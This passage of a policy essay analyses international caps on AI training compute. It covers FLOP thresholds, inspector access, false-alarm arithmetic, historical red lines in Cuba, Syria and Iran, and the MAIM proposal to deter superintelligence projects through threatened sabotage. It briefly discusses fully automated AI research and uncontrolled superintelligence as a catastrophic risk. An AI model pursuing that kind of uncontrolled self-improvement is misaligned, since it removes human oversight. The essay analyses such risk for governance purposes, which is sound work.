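A treaty could and should settle these questions in a long annex, but an annex written this year would not cover next year's training methods. Raising the limit to 2 × 10^25 FLOP would not help, because an argument about the teacher model would replace the one about synthetic data. Schelling remarked that a bargainer who dislikes the obvious outcome can try to confuse matters by finding multiple definitions for every term, and a government that wanted to escape a FLOP cap would have many definitions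 to dispute.

### Lines of kind

Governments could try to forbid something that either happens or doesn't. Replacing FLOP with a better measurement would not solve the problem, because other measurements of AI, such as how well a model predicts text, are also matters of degree.

"No new frontier training" is the simplest rule to state. Existing models would stay, and nobody would train a stronger one. MIRI mentions this as one possible aim for a cap, for instance if people worry that even small improvements would eliminate jobs. Outsiders would have a fair chance of spotting the largest violations, because a run on 100,000 chips is hard to hide. The rule also tracks the danger quite closely, provided that it covers further training of old models. But negotiators would have to define "frontier". If they define it by capability, nobody can be sure that a run broke the rule until it is over,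 and defining it by compute brings back a FLOP number. A ban on all AI training would need no such definition and would be as clear as "no gas", but it would also stop researchers from training small models for weather forecasting or medical scans.

"No fully automated AI research" more directly addresses what people fear, which is AI that builds more capable AI without human involvement. MIRI singles out this ability as especially important, partly because its spread would make restrictions on research harder to verify. But outsiders could hardly detect a violation, because a data centre draws much the same power whether people or programs design its experiments. The word "fully" is also vague. If AI agents plan and run a thousand experiments overnight and a manager approves the results in the morning, a government could say that a human was in charge. This vagueness would be especially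 dangerous if rivals treated automated research as a trigger for sabotage, as some strategists propose.

"No unmonitored clusters" is the best of the three for rivals who distrust each other. It still requires a number, since somebody must decide how many chips make a cluster, and MIRI concedes that its own choice of sixteen H100s probably can't be monitored reliably. A higher number would be easier to enforce but would leave more room for secret training. The exact number hardly matters, though, for the giant sites that worry governments most, because inspectors are either in the building or not. If a government turns them away, everyone can see that the refusal is deliberate, and the government can't blame a faulty chip or a different way of counting synthetic data. Refusing inspectors is therefore much more like crossing the Yalu than training a model with 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP is.

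The weakness of this rule is that a company could train a catastrophic model in front of inspectors who had no instructions to stop it. Inspectors would still need a limit to apply, and FLOP is the most practical one available, though any fixed number will protect less as algorithms improve. MIRI's scheme would add a difference of kind here too, because monitored runs could use only algorithms that existed before the agreement. Inspectors would check the methods against an approved list as well as adding up the operations.

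So the access rule could serve as the public line between governments, and the FLOP cap as a working rule for inspectors. Technical staff who could read the logs would then review a disputed total first, and leaders would not have to judge it from satellite pictures. This arrangement needs more access than either Washington or Beijing has offered.

### An exception for one laboratory

Some proposals for a compute cap would let a single international laboratory train above it. The world could then get the benefits of stronger AI without a race between countries.

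Governments fear what a rival would do with powerful AI that it controlled, and joint ownership of the laboratory would help with that fear. If loss of control were the only danger, there would be a convincing objection that a cap exists because nobody knows how to build very powerful AI safely, and an international team wouldn't know either. Other countries will want any models just above the cap that are safe, and the laboratory shouldn't build any that aren't.

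Schelling's history suggests that exceptions for good causes can weaken a barrier. In his Nobel lecture, he recalled plans to use nuclear explosions to dig harbours and redirect rivers, and a 1970s proposal to generate clean electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. American arms controllers and energy analysts dismissed the electricity scheme without argument. The main objection to peaceful explosions was that they would get the world used to nuclear explosions. A country could also call its first nuclear test a peaceful explosion, as India did in 1974. Schelling also thought that an official who disliked a barrier, as Dulles did, might try to breach it when little was at stake, so that it would be weaker later. A government tired of a compute cap could use a large training run for cancer research in the same way.

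However, some exceptions do less damage than others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty makes an enormous exception for states that exploded a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967. Many countries resent it, but they all know which five states qualify. A rule that nobody may train above the limit except at one specified address would be nearly as clear, and inspectors could check it.

Exceptions based on purpose are much worse, because outsiders can see a data centre but not what its owners intend. The most troublesome is the exception for national security, which already exists in domestic law. The Ministry of Science and ICT points out that South Korea's law and the EU's both exclude AI used for national security. If negotiators copied that exclusion into an international cap, each government could classify its largest training run as a defence project, and the cap would no longer cover the runs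 its rival feared most.

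## How can a sharp line turn a small crossing into a crisis?

Critics of sharp limits worry most about the first suspected breach, even when the cap has no exemptions. A government that has promised to act at a specific threshold may feel forced to respond to an overrun it would otherwise have ignored. Its rival, expecting this, may then do things that make the overrun look worse.

### From a reading to a confrontation

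Suppose the United States and China have banned training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and an American president has publicly promised to stop any breach. Analysts then estimate from a Chinese data centre's power use that a run there has reached 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The extra 10% makes almost no difference to what the model can do. Without the promise, the president might ask Beijing for an explanation and wait a month for the answer.

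The promise makes it harder for a leader to wait. Political scientists use the term *audience cost* for the penalty a leader faces at home for making a threat and then dropping it. In survey experiments by Michael Tomz, Americans thought less of a president who threatened force and backed down than of one who had stayed out from the start. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard doubted that this matters much in real crises, because leaders seldom make threats so clear that they can't back out of them. But a numerical limit in a treaty leaves less room for reinterpretation than most threats do. Allies may add to the pressure if they wonder whether a government that ignores a breach of the AI cap would also ignore an attack on them.

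Beijing might reply that its engineers had to repeat some work or that it counts synthetic data differently, but it would give the same explanations if it were cheating.

Meanwhile, the president may fear that a month is too long. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) describes a race driven by the belief that the first state to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work, will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A president who believes this would see every day of a suspicious run as dangerous. A run on 100,000 H100s at half their top speed goes from 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP in under two and a half days.

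So the president orders preparations for sabotage, and Chinese intelligence notices. Even if Beijing has done nothing wrong, it now has reason to fear losing its data centre. It copies the half-trained model to other sites, moves some of the chips and hurries to finish the run, all of which looks like guilt to Washington. *Tying The Adversary's Hands*, a dissertation on unwanted escalation, treats provocation as a danger separate from accidents and misread signals, because harsh words and small military moves can escalate a crisis further than anyone intended.

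### Most alarms would be false

First, the president's estimate is probably wrong. Suppose 2 of 100 training projects near the limit violate it. Monitors catch 90% of violators but also wrongly flag 5% of compliant projects. On average, they flag 1.8 violators and 4.9 compliant projects, so only about 27% of alarms are real.

| | Violators | Compliant projects | Chance that a flagged project is a violator |
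|---|---|---|---|
| All projects | 2 | 98 | |
| One check flags | 1.8 | 4.9 | 27% |
| Two independent checks both flag | 1.62 | 0.245 | 87% |

The monitors are fairly accurate, but compliant projects outnumber violators by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate produces more false alarms than real ones. If 20 of the 100 projects were violators, the same monitors would produce 18 real alarms and 4 false ones, so 82% of alarms would be real. An alarm is therefore less likely to be real when the agreement is working well. Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. If monitors check a compliant site every month, and each check has a separate 5% chance of a false alarm, the site has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

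A second, independent check with the same error rates raises the chance of a real violation from 27% to 87% if it also flags the project, and lowers it to about 4% if it doesn't. Either result is easier to act on than the first alarm alone. However, both checks flag only 81% of violators, so a rule that requires both will miss some that a single check would have found.

Fear of delay can make a leader act before a second check. Suppose a president thinks that ignoring a real violation would be ten times as bad as sabotaging an innocent project. Sabotage then looks worthwhile whenever the chance of a violation is above about 9%. The first alarm puts the chance above that level, even though the alarm is probably false. If the president can wait, a second check that finds no violation lowers the chance to 4%, and sabotage no longer looks worthwhile.

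The rival's reaction can also mislead Washington. Suppose 90% of violators and 60% of innocent governments would rush to finish and hide their work if they saw preparations for an attack. Seeing such a rush should then raise Washington's estimate that the rival is violating the agreement only from 27% to about 36%. But if Washington wrongly believes that just 10% of innocent governments would react this way, its estimate rises to about 77%, and it treats frightened behaviour as strong evidence of a violation.

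### Why a second check often repeats the first mistake

The 87% figure assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently, which real checks seldom do. Two agencies may work from the same satellite pictures. Measurements of electricity use and heat would both be too high if the site's cooling system used an unusual amount of power. Analysts may also share an assumption about chip efficiency, or the second team may know the first team's conclusion before it starts. A rival that has built a decoy will have designed it to mislead both teams.

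Suppose half of the first check's false alarms have a cause that also fools the second check. The second check then repeats about 2.6 of the 4.9 false alarms. If it still confirms 1.62 real violations, only 39% of twice-flagged projects are violators, and most of the benefit of a second check is lost. A better second check would use evidence other than the power data, such as training logs examined by an inspector.

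### Cuba, 1962

The Cuban Missile Crisis shows nearly every part of this mechanism. In the summer of 1962, the Soviet Union was sending weapons to Fidel Castro's government in Cuba, and President Kennedy's opponents said he was doing too little about it. In a Gallup poll that September, 94% of respondents had heard about "our troubles with Cuba", according to University of Virginia Press' *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4*. Kennedy first drew his line on September 4. He had reason to fear a leak about the latest weapons and wanted to tell the public himself, according to *Tuesday, September 4, 1962*, a historical account of that day.

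Kennedy's *Statement on Cuba* (1962) acknowledged that Cuba had Soviet anti-aircraft missiles and about 3,500 Soviet technicians. It reported no evidence of Soviet bases, offensive ground-to-ground missiles or organised combat forces from the Soviet bloc, and warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if this were otherwise. Kennedy issued a similar warning on 13 September. His speechwriter Theodore Sorensen later said that Kennedy had drawn the line where he thought the Soviets would not go. But they had decided months earlier to send nuclear missiles, and the first arrived within days of the statement. The warning came too late to prevent that decision, but it still committed Kennedy to respond.

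American spy planes photographed the missile sites in mid-October, and Kennedy's advisers met on the evening of the 16th. Naftali and Zelikow's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962* is a transcript of Kennedy's tape of the discussion. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned that it would be "really catastrophic" to act on a bad guess about what the missiles were. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had spent part of the day trying and failing to prove that they were not medium-range missiles.

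These checks were useful, but they relied on the same photographs. The analysts also had some separate evidence about Soviet missiles in general, from the reports of a Soviet officer who spied for the West. Even so, because they saw no oxygen equipment, they all wrongly thought the missiles used solid fuel. The missiles actually used a liquid fuel that did not need oxygen tanks. Marshall Carter, who briefed the meeting for the CIA, said the missiles could be ready within two weeks, but that missiles using liquid oxygen would take considerably longer. The two-week estimate therefore depended partly on the absence of oxygen equipment in the photographs.

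The transcript shows that officials feared waiting. McNamara thought an open diplomatic approach would almost rule out a later attack, because the missiles might be ready by then. The military chiefs opposed low-level reconnaissance flights, which would have provided better evidence, because they might "tip our hand" and lose the advantage of surprise. Secretary of State Dean Rusk saw a similar risk in warning Castro, who might move anti-aircraft guns around the missiles. But Rusk also feared that striking without telling America's allies could split the alliance, so concern for allies was a reason for caution as well as for action.

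Later that evening Kennedy regretted his September warnings. He said he should have declared the month before that "we don't care", but because the United States had promised not to allow missiles, it would face greater risks if it did nothing. McNamara told the meeting he thought the missiles did not change the military balance at all and the problem was mainly domestic politics. The military chiefs disagreed. When Kennedy (1962) addressed the nation on 22 October, he listed his own public warnings among the things the Soviet Union had defied.

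This is strong evidence that the line added pressure. But Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead of bombing the sites. The blockade gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to reconsider, although work on the missiles continued quickly. Khrushchev removed the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy was free to choose the blockade because his warning had not specified what he would do. Some strategists recommend this kind of deliberate ambiguity.

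### Syria, 2012–13

President Obama drew a much looser line in August 2012, during Syria's civil war. He told reporters that his calculations would change if "a whole bunch of chemical weapons" started moving around or being used, but he did not say how many. In April 2013 the White House told Congress that intelligence agencies believed, with varying degrees of confidence, that Syria had probably used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale. Obama asked for better evidence, and in June, after his government became more certain, he promised military support to the rebels.

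On 21 August a sarin attack on suburbs of Damascus killed more than 1,400 people, by the American government's estimate. The attack was too large to dismiss as a doubtful case. Obama prepared air strikes, but the British Parliament voted against joining them, and he then asked Congress to approve them. Before Congress could decide, the United States and Russia agreed in mid-September to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Inspectors supervised the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but Syria had not declared everything, and its forces used sarin again in 2017.

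In the Syrian crisis there was a public promise, an ambiguous first signal and heavy pressure to act, but hardly anyone feared that a few weeks' delay would be fatal to the United States. Obama could wait for better evidence in April and for Congress in September. Syria also had little hope of gaining a lasting advantage over the United States by rushing. Leaders who suspected a run towards superintelligence would not have as much time if they believed it could soon produce an unbeatable lead.

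Of the three cases, Syria most clearly supports the claim that a line can matter more than the harm done. In May 2013, a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2013), a think tank, called the distinction between chemical and conventional weapons arbitrary, because conventional weapons had already killed more than 70,000 people. Those deaths did not bring the United States close to air strikes, but a chemical attack that killed about 2% as many people did. Obama's promise alone may not explain the difference, though, because the taboo on chemical weapons is much older than his remark.

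Dan Altman, a political scientist who studies red lines, has suggested how a leader whose red line is crossed can avoid both attacking and backing down. The state that crossed it will usually fear retaliation for a short time, and during that time the leader can agree not to attack in return for concessions. The agreement on Syria's weapons fits this idea. After a breach of a compute cap, a leader could, for example, let the rival keep a model if it admits inspectors. Such a trade works only if the violator still fears an attack and the leader can resist pressure to attack at once.

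### Iran, 2012

In a speech at the United Nations in September 2012, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a line on a cartoon of a bomb and said the world should stop Iran before it had enough medium-enriched uranium for a bomb. Enrichment raises the share of the kind of uranium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to 3–5%, and bombs use about 90%. Iran was enriching some to 20%, which takes most of the work needed to reach 90%. Analysts took Netanyahu's line to mean about 240 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20%.

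Even close allies disagreed about where the line should be. Hymans and Gratias write that Obama insisted Iran must not have a nuclear weapon, while Netanyahu insisted it must not have the capability to build one. They argue that Netanyahu's position treated having enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb as roughly equivalent to having the bomb. The disagreement resembles the choice in AI between limiting training compute and limiting dangerous capabilities. Brewer and Miller (2021) explain in *A Redline for Iran?* that waiting for a weapon is a problem in practice because inspectors can track enriched uranium, but the later work of turning it into a warhead is much harder to detect and stop.

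Netanyahu's line did not lead to a crisis of this kind, because Iran stayed below it. Iran turned part of its 20% enriched uranium into reactor fuel and kept the remaining stock below 200 kilograms until November 2013, when it agreed to stop enriching to 20%. It also installed more centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and enlarged its stock of less enriched uranium, neither of which crossed the line. Israel did not openly bomb Iran's enrichment plants until June 2025, after Iran had broken the limits of a later agreement in stages.

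The outcome partly supports *Defining Our Red Lines* (Singh, 2012), which argued that red lines on Iran would help diplomacy and prevent conflict rather than lead automatically to war. Iran could calculate how much uranium it had and stay below a known amount, as supporters of a sharp compute cap hope a rival would. But sanctions were also hurting Iran at the time, so its restraint doesn't prove that the line worked.

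### Finding the weak places in a line

Altman's research offers a broader test than three famous cases. His 2015 doctoral thesis, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, describes a crisis as a contest between a state that tries to take something and another that uses red lines to stop it. The first state often uses a *fait accompli*, in which it takes a limited gain without permission and bets that the other will accept the loss rather than fight. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 is an example.

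Altman argues that states look for weaknesses in a red line and exploit them. With Nicholas Miller, he applied the idea to attempts to stop countries from getting nuclear weapons. A line can be weak in four ways:

- An *arbitrary* line has no obvious reason to be where it is, so a small step over it looks harmless. In 1984 President Reagan asked Pakistan not to enrich uranium above 5%. Pakistan did so anyway, and the United States kept sending aid until 1990.
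- An *imprecise* line leaves room to argue about what counts as crossing it. Israel promised not to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In 1968 its ambassador told American officials that an untested and unannounced weapon would not count.
- An *incomplete* line leaves another route open. A ban on extracting plutonium from reactor fuel does not stop a state that can enrich uranium instead.
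- An *unverifiable* line lets a state cross without anyone noticing. Iraq ran a large secret enrichment programme in the 1980s, and inspectors discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War.

Even with hindsight, historians struggle to classify nuclear programmes precisely. Two widely used lists differ on whether Argentina, Australia, Egypt and Taiwan actively pursued a bomb or only explored the idea. A ban on nuclear tests avoids most of this imprecision because a test is a distinct event that instruments can usually detect, but a state can still build a bomb without testing it.

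A compute cap is arbitrary. Disputed counts, uncounted inference and secret data centres could also expose it to the other three weaknesses. Detailed rules and inspections can reduce those three, but they can't make 10^25 a natural stopping place.

In the thesis, Altman tests the theory on Cuba and on the Berlin Blockade of 1948–49, when Soviet forces closed the roads and railways to the western half of the city. Neither side wanted to fire first. The western powers flew supplies over the blockade, so the Soviets could stop them only by shooting down aircraft. Altman also collected all the cases since 1918 in which a state seized a piece of territory in this way. Two-thirds of these land grabs targeted a grey area, such as an island between two countries or a disputed border.

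Grey areas made land grabs more common but also less likely to lead to war. Similarly, in the presentation *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, Altman (2018) counted 36 seizures of islands since 1918, of which only one, Argentina's seizure of the Falklands in 1982, provoked a war. Altman warned that "a clear declaratory policy is no panacea" and often preferred tripwires, small forces that an attacker would have to fight. Inspectors inside a data centre could play a similar role, because a government would have to expel them openly.

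Altman's results give reasons to expect that a sharper compute limit would be crossed less often, but that each crossing would be more likely to cause a conflict. If the sharper limit cuts the number of crossings to a third, it reduces the overall risk only if each remaining crossing is less than three times as likely to cause a conflict as before. The results don't show which change would be larger for AI, which makes the limit harder to choose.

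A state using salami tactics advances by steps that are each too small to provoke the threatened response. Altman and Miller found that these tactics, though a common worry, are rare in peacetime disputes over land. They list only seven groups of cases since 1918. Such tactics might be easier with compute than with territory, because a training run can grow by 1% without any soldiers moving.

### What the record leaves out

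These studies mostly cover lines that somebody challenged. A line that a rival respects may leave no crisis to study, so a sample of crises can make red lines look more dangerous than they are. Leaders also choose where to draw lines. Some draw them where trouble is already likely, which makes the lines appear to cause it. Others, as Sorensen described, draw them where they expect no challenge, which makes lines look more effective than they are.

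Similarly, the finding that two-thirds of land grabs targeted grey areas does not by itself show that grey areas were more likely to be seized. Researchers would also have to count the places that nobody seized. For example, if there were 60 grabs in 600 grey areas and 30 at 3,000 clear borders, the rate would be 10% for grey areas and 1% for clear borders. If there were only 300 clear borders, both rates would be 10%, and greyness would not have mattered.

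One of 36 island seizures led to war, but states presumably chose islands they expected to take without one, so the chance that an average seizure causes a war isn't necessarily 3%. Altman and Miller also caution that states may violate a weak line for reasons unrelated to its weakness. Their cases still show how governments exploit a badly drawn limit, but negotiators can't use them to estimate how often a well-drawn one would fail.

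### Is it the line or the stakes?

Many people would reply that crises come from the stakes. On this view, nuclear missiles 90 miles from Florida would have alarmed any president, and a Chinese run that seemed close to superintelligence would alarm Washington with or without a cap. Lebovic's *Red Lines and Green Lights* (2016) similarly complains that the debate about Iran focused too much on where to put a line and too little on what Iran wanted. South Asian Voices' *Review Advancing without Attacking in India Pakistan Conflict Dynamics* also argues that Altman's account does not fit India and Pakistan, because neither avoids using force when an opportunity arises.

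Cuba gives this reply some support. Kennedy's September statement named organised combat forces in the same sentence as missiles, and by October the Soviet Union had about 41,000 troops on the island. American officials greatly underestimated the number, but they did identify combat units during the crisis and treated them as much less serious than the missiles. If a public warning were enough to create a crisis, the troops should have caused more trouble than they did.

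Still, the two explanations can both be partly true. High stakes may be necessary for a crisis, while a line determines which small event starts it. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2025) report some indication that the early stages of international crises are the most volatile. Under a cap, the evidence would also be weakest in the first hours after an alarm.

The best evidence would come from comparing events just below and just above a line. If governments react only to the stakes, they should respond to a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP only slightly more strongly than to one of 0.9 × 10^25, because the models would be almost equally capable. A sudden jump in the response at 10^25 would suggest that the line itself affects the reaction. Private records can also help if they show whether leaders would have acted without an earlier promise. Kennedy's regret is useful evidence of this kind, although a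 leader under stress may not know what he would otherwise have done.

No country has yet enforced an international compute cap, so researchers would have to begin with simulations. They could give teams of experienced officials the same intelligence about a suspicious training run, and tell a random half of the teams that their president had publicly promised to stop any run above 10^25 operations. If those teams chose sabotage much more often, the promise would be a likely cause. The players would not face real voters or a real rival, but researchers could hold the stakes constant, which is almost never possible when comparing historical crises.

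## Would a vaguer line be safer?

Some strategists think rivals could deter dangerous AI projects without agreeing on a precise limit, because nobody can hold a government to a figure it never named. Kennedy, for example, came to regret his public warnings over Cuba. The best-known proposal for this kind of deterrence is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, which relies on the threat of sabotage. Much of the debate over MAIM is about whether a threat can work when nobody knows exactly what would trigger it.

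### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The idea comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which argues that a state racing to build superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it can control the result, because it could use a superintelligence it controlled to dominate them, and one it didn't control could kill everyone. The rivals would therefore try to disable the project early, secretly if possible and openly if necessary. A government that expected this would have little reason to start.

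The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War. But MAIM works by threatening to stop a project, while nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation, which requires the victim to know who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if its owner could never identify the saboteur.

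Under MAIM, a state should expect sabotage if "any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". The trigger is therefore a rival's opinion, which no inspector can measure. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe one project that should count as such a risk, an "intelligence recursion", their name for fully automated AI research. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if research overall went only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year. They also want rivals to inspect each other's data centres, so that nobody attacks a centre that only runs consumer services.

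### What would the rival look for?

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the line. Nobody should be able to do the dangerous thing without crossing it, the other side must be able to monitor it, and governments must be able to communicate it clearly. He doubts that a line at fully automated AI research would work. Each new model already speeds up research a little more, so a company could approach full automation in steps, none of which would justify an attack. By the time AI was clearly doing the research without people, it might be too late to respond.

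Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. That would leave time to act, but the two governments could disagree about whether the recursion had begun. A line drawn earlier, at a dangerous ability, would be hard to monitor, because even developers can't be sure of a model's abilities in advance, and a foreign intelligence service would know less.

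Abecassis also finds a circular argument in MAIM. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept inspections. But a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could threaten something else that the rival values, though this would look like blackmail.

Demanding access to a very large data centre first can break the circle, because a refusal is visible from outside. Abecassis would prefer lines at an earlier stage, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power. Such lines would make MAIM much more like an ordinary compute agreement.

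Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that gradual AI progress has no unmistakable event like a missile launch, which radar can detect. They also question whether a government would carry out a threat of sabotage. A 2018 US government review of nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China would have to risk nuclear war to stop an American project, and might still fail. Governments also treat training AI as normal business and an attack on a data centre as an outrage, so world opinion would be against a saboteur from the start.

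Sabotage may also do too little damage to deter anyone. Abecassis describes exercises in which people played the American and Chinese governments. The teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but this slowed AI development on both sides without stopping it. He admits the sample is small. Still, a delay of a few months would do little to deter a government that hopes to dominate the world.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, worried more about what would happen if governments took the threat seriously. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) reviewed MAIM soon after its publication. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* later restated the concern that there is "no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack". Each side would study the other with near-paranoid intensity, which could produce "a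 hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A state that finished first might also be able to block any attack, which gives each state a reason to hurry.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, so no single moment would give one state total control. If so, a vague line would be especially hard to apply, but states would also have less reason to start a war over it. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make their own societies harder to damage.

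Hendrycks and Khoja object that many of these dangers come from the race itself. A government that feared a rival's superintelligence might consider an attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM. The objection is fair, and it resembles the argument that high stakes cause crises whatever lines governments draw. But it doesn't help governments choose between vague and precise lines.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that China would take effective action against American projects, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The estimates are one person's judgements, but they show how quickly confidence falls when a strategy depends on several uncertain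 steps.

### Do rivals need to know exactly?

In response to the complaint about unclear lines, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence works by changing what a rival expects, and that governments can do this through deliberate ambiguity and continuing talks as well as precise lines. They note that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid, although the United States has never specified exactly how destructive an attack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. Delaney similarly points out that Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would ever shoot.

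Both examples show that a vague threat can deter, but they also show its limits. In 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had broken into the networks of energy and water companies, apparently to be able to disrupt services in a future conflict. The vague threat may have helped to prevent a national blackout, but it didn't stop the hackers from preparing for one. In AI, the preparations are themselves the problem, because a long series of small advances could produce the system that rivals fear.

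A threat can be vague about the forbidden act or about the punishment. Under the American policy of "strategic ambiguity" on Taiwan, Washington doesn't say whether it would fight, but everyone can recognise a Chinese invasion. Kennedy's warnings over Cuba were also much clearer about the forbidden act than about the punishment. When the act is clear, a leader can choose a mild response without denying that anything happened. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is vague about both the punishment and most of the acts that would bring it on.

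Hendrycks and Khoja make another comparison with the law, which often requires people to behave "reasonably" without defining the word. They suggest that tax law, with its precise rules, is unusually fragile. They overstate the contrast, since American tax law itself lets companies deduct "reasonable" salaries. More importantly, courts decide what is reasonable and publish their decisions, so the word gradually becomes clearer. Two rival governments have no court that both would obey, and they can't learn from thousands of small cases before a serious one arises.

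The best argument for a vague limit is that it lets leaders ignore a small overrun. It also keeps a rival from safely planning a training run at 99% of the limit.

However, Hendrycks and Khoja don't want the line to stay vague. They agree that a threat to attack any project that reaches "AGI" would be too vague to guide a rival, and they expect detailed talks to make the lines clearer over time. The remaining disagreement is whether vague threats can keep the peace while governments work out better ones.

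### When doubt deters, and when it invites attack

Game theorists have studied a related kind of ambiguity, in which a state hides what weapons it has. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a large armed power facing a small one that may have acquired weapons of mass destruction and can refuse inspections. Some leaders of the large power would never attack, some would attack regardless, and others, the opportunists, would attack if they thought the small power was weak.

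In this model, inspections can give the small power a strong reason to arm, because an opportunist will attack if inspectors reveal that it is unarmed. If it can keep its rivals unsure whether it is armed, it gets some protection without paying for weapons. Under some conditions, this secrecy leaves both the small power and the large power better off. But the large power gains nothing from the secrecy if the small power would stay unarmed even under inspection.

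A simplified version of the opportunist's choice shows when doubt about whether a state is armed protects it. Suppose attacking an unarmed opponent is worth 2 to the large power, and attacking an armed one is worth 10 less, or −8. Leaving an armed opponent alone is worth −2, because its weapons might spread. If p is the chance that the opponent is armed, attacking is worth 2 − 10p on average and leaving it alone is worth −2p. Attacking is better only when p is below 25%. A weak state is therefore safe from the large power if it can make the chance look like 40%.

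Now suppose the large power thinks its opponent is reckless and might give the weapons to terrorists, so that leaving it armed would have a payoff of −11. Waiting is then worth −11p, which is less than the 2 − 10p from attacking, whatever p is. The large power's incentive to attack grows with the chance that the weapons exist, but it attacks even when that chance is low, so doubt no longer protects the small power.

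According to research that Baliga and Sjöström cite, Saddam Hussein no longer had weapons of mass destruction but refused to remove all doubt about it, because he thought the truth would encourage his enemies to attack. His enemies treated the doubt as a reason to invade Iraq in 2003.

Superintelligence looks more like the reckless case. MAIM assumes that a rival's success would be intolerable, so a state that hides its progress should expect more sabotage. The comparison isn't exact, because the model has one strong country, one weak country and inspectors who never make mistakes. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* analyses a state with two opponents, one tempted to attack if the state looks weak and the other if it seems to be growing strong. Whether ambiguity can last depends on how hawkish the opponents are and how accurate their intelligence is. With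 an AI project, a single rival could have both reasons to attack.

The model also gives a reason for caution about using threats to obtain inspections. When Baliga and Sjöström let the large power send a message first, the opportunists make the tough demand that leads to inspections. Doves and hawks don't need the information because they already know what they will do. The demand gives the small power more reason to arm. Similarly, a government that must open its data centres under threat of sabotage may suspect that its rival is choosing targets.

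MAIM is mainly ambiguous about how much AI progress a rival will tolerate. To see the effect, suppose a state can train a model with up to 15 units of compute, each worth 1 to it, and its rival will sabotage any project that passes a trigger level of compute. In one version, the state knows the trigger is 10 units. In the other, the trigger is equally likely to be anywhere from 5 to 15.

| Cost of being sabotaged | Trigger known to be at 10 | Trigger anywhere from 5 to 15 |
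|---|---|---|
| 6 | State stops at 10 | State goes to 15, where sabotage is certain |
| 12 | State stops at 10 | State stops at 5 |

With the uncertain trigger, each unit beyond 5 raises the chance of sabotage by ten percentage points. If sabotage causes a loss of 6, each extra unit adds an expected loss of 0.6, which is less than the gain of 1, so the state keeps going. If sabotage causes a loss of 12, the expected loss per unit is 1.2, so the state stops at 5. Ambiguity therefore produces more caution than a known line when the threat is severe, but no caution when it is mild. Abecassis's doubt about whether sabotage would hurt enough is an especially strong objection if the line is vague.

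### Poker chips and a shared catastrophe

Economists have tested how people behave when they know a threshold exists but not where it is. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports one such test, with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in groups of ten. The research was motivated by climate change, but the students were not told this. Each player could buy ten poker chips for €0.10 each and ten more for €1 each. Every chip earned €0.05 for each member of the group, but if the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15.

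The players first proposed a target for the group and pledged how many chips each would buy, though neither was binding. When they knew that they needed 150 chips, 8 of 10 groups bought enough. In both groups that failed, one player bought far fewer chips than promised. When the players knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all 10 groups succeeded.

When a computerised wheel chose the threshold, between 100 and 200, after everyone had bought their chips, no group bought enough to be safe. These players proposed a higher target on average than those who knew the threshold (166 chips compared with 152), but they bought fewer chips (77 compared with 151).

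One player's incentives explain this. Buying an expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05, for a net cost of €0.95. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which saves the buyer only €0.15 on average. Each player therefore has a reason to leave the expense to the others, even though the ten players together gain €2 from each chip and would all do better if everyone bought the maximum.

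With a narrower range, each chip makes more difference. Dividing €15 by €0.95 gives 15.8 chips, the widest range in which a player still has a reason to buy when the others do their share. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with ranges on either side of it:

| Where the threshold could be | Groups that bought enough to be safe | Players who kept their pledges |
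|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
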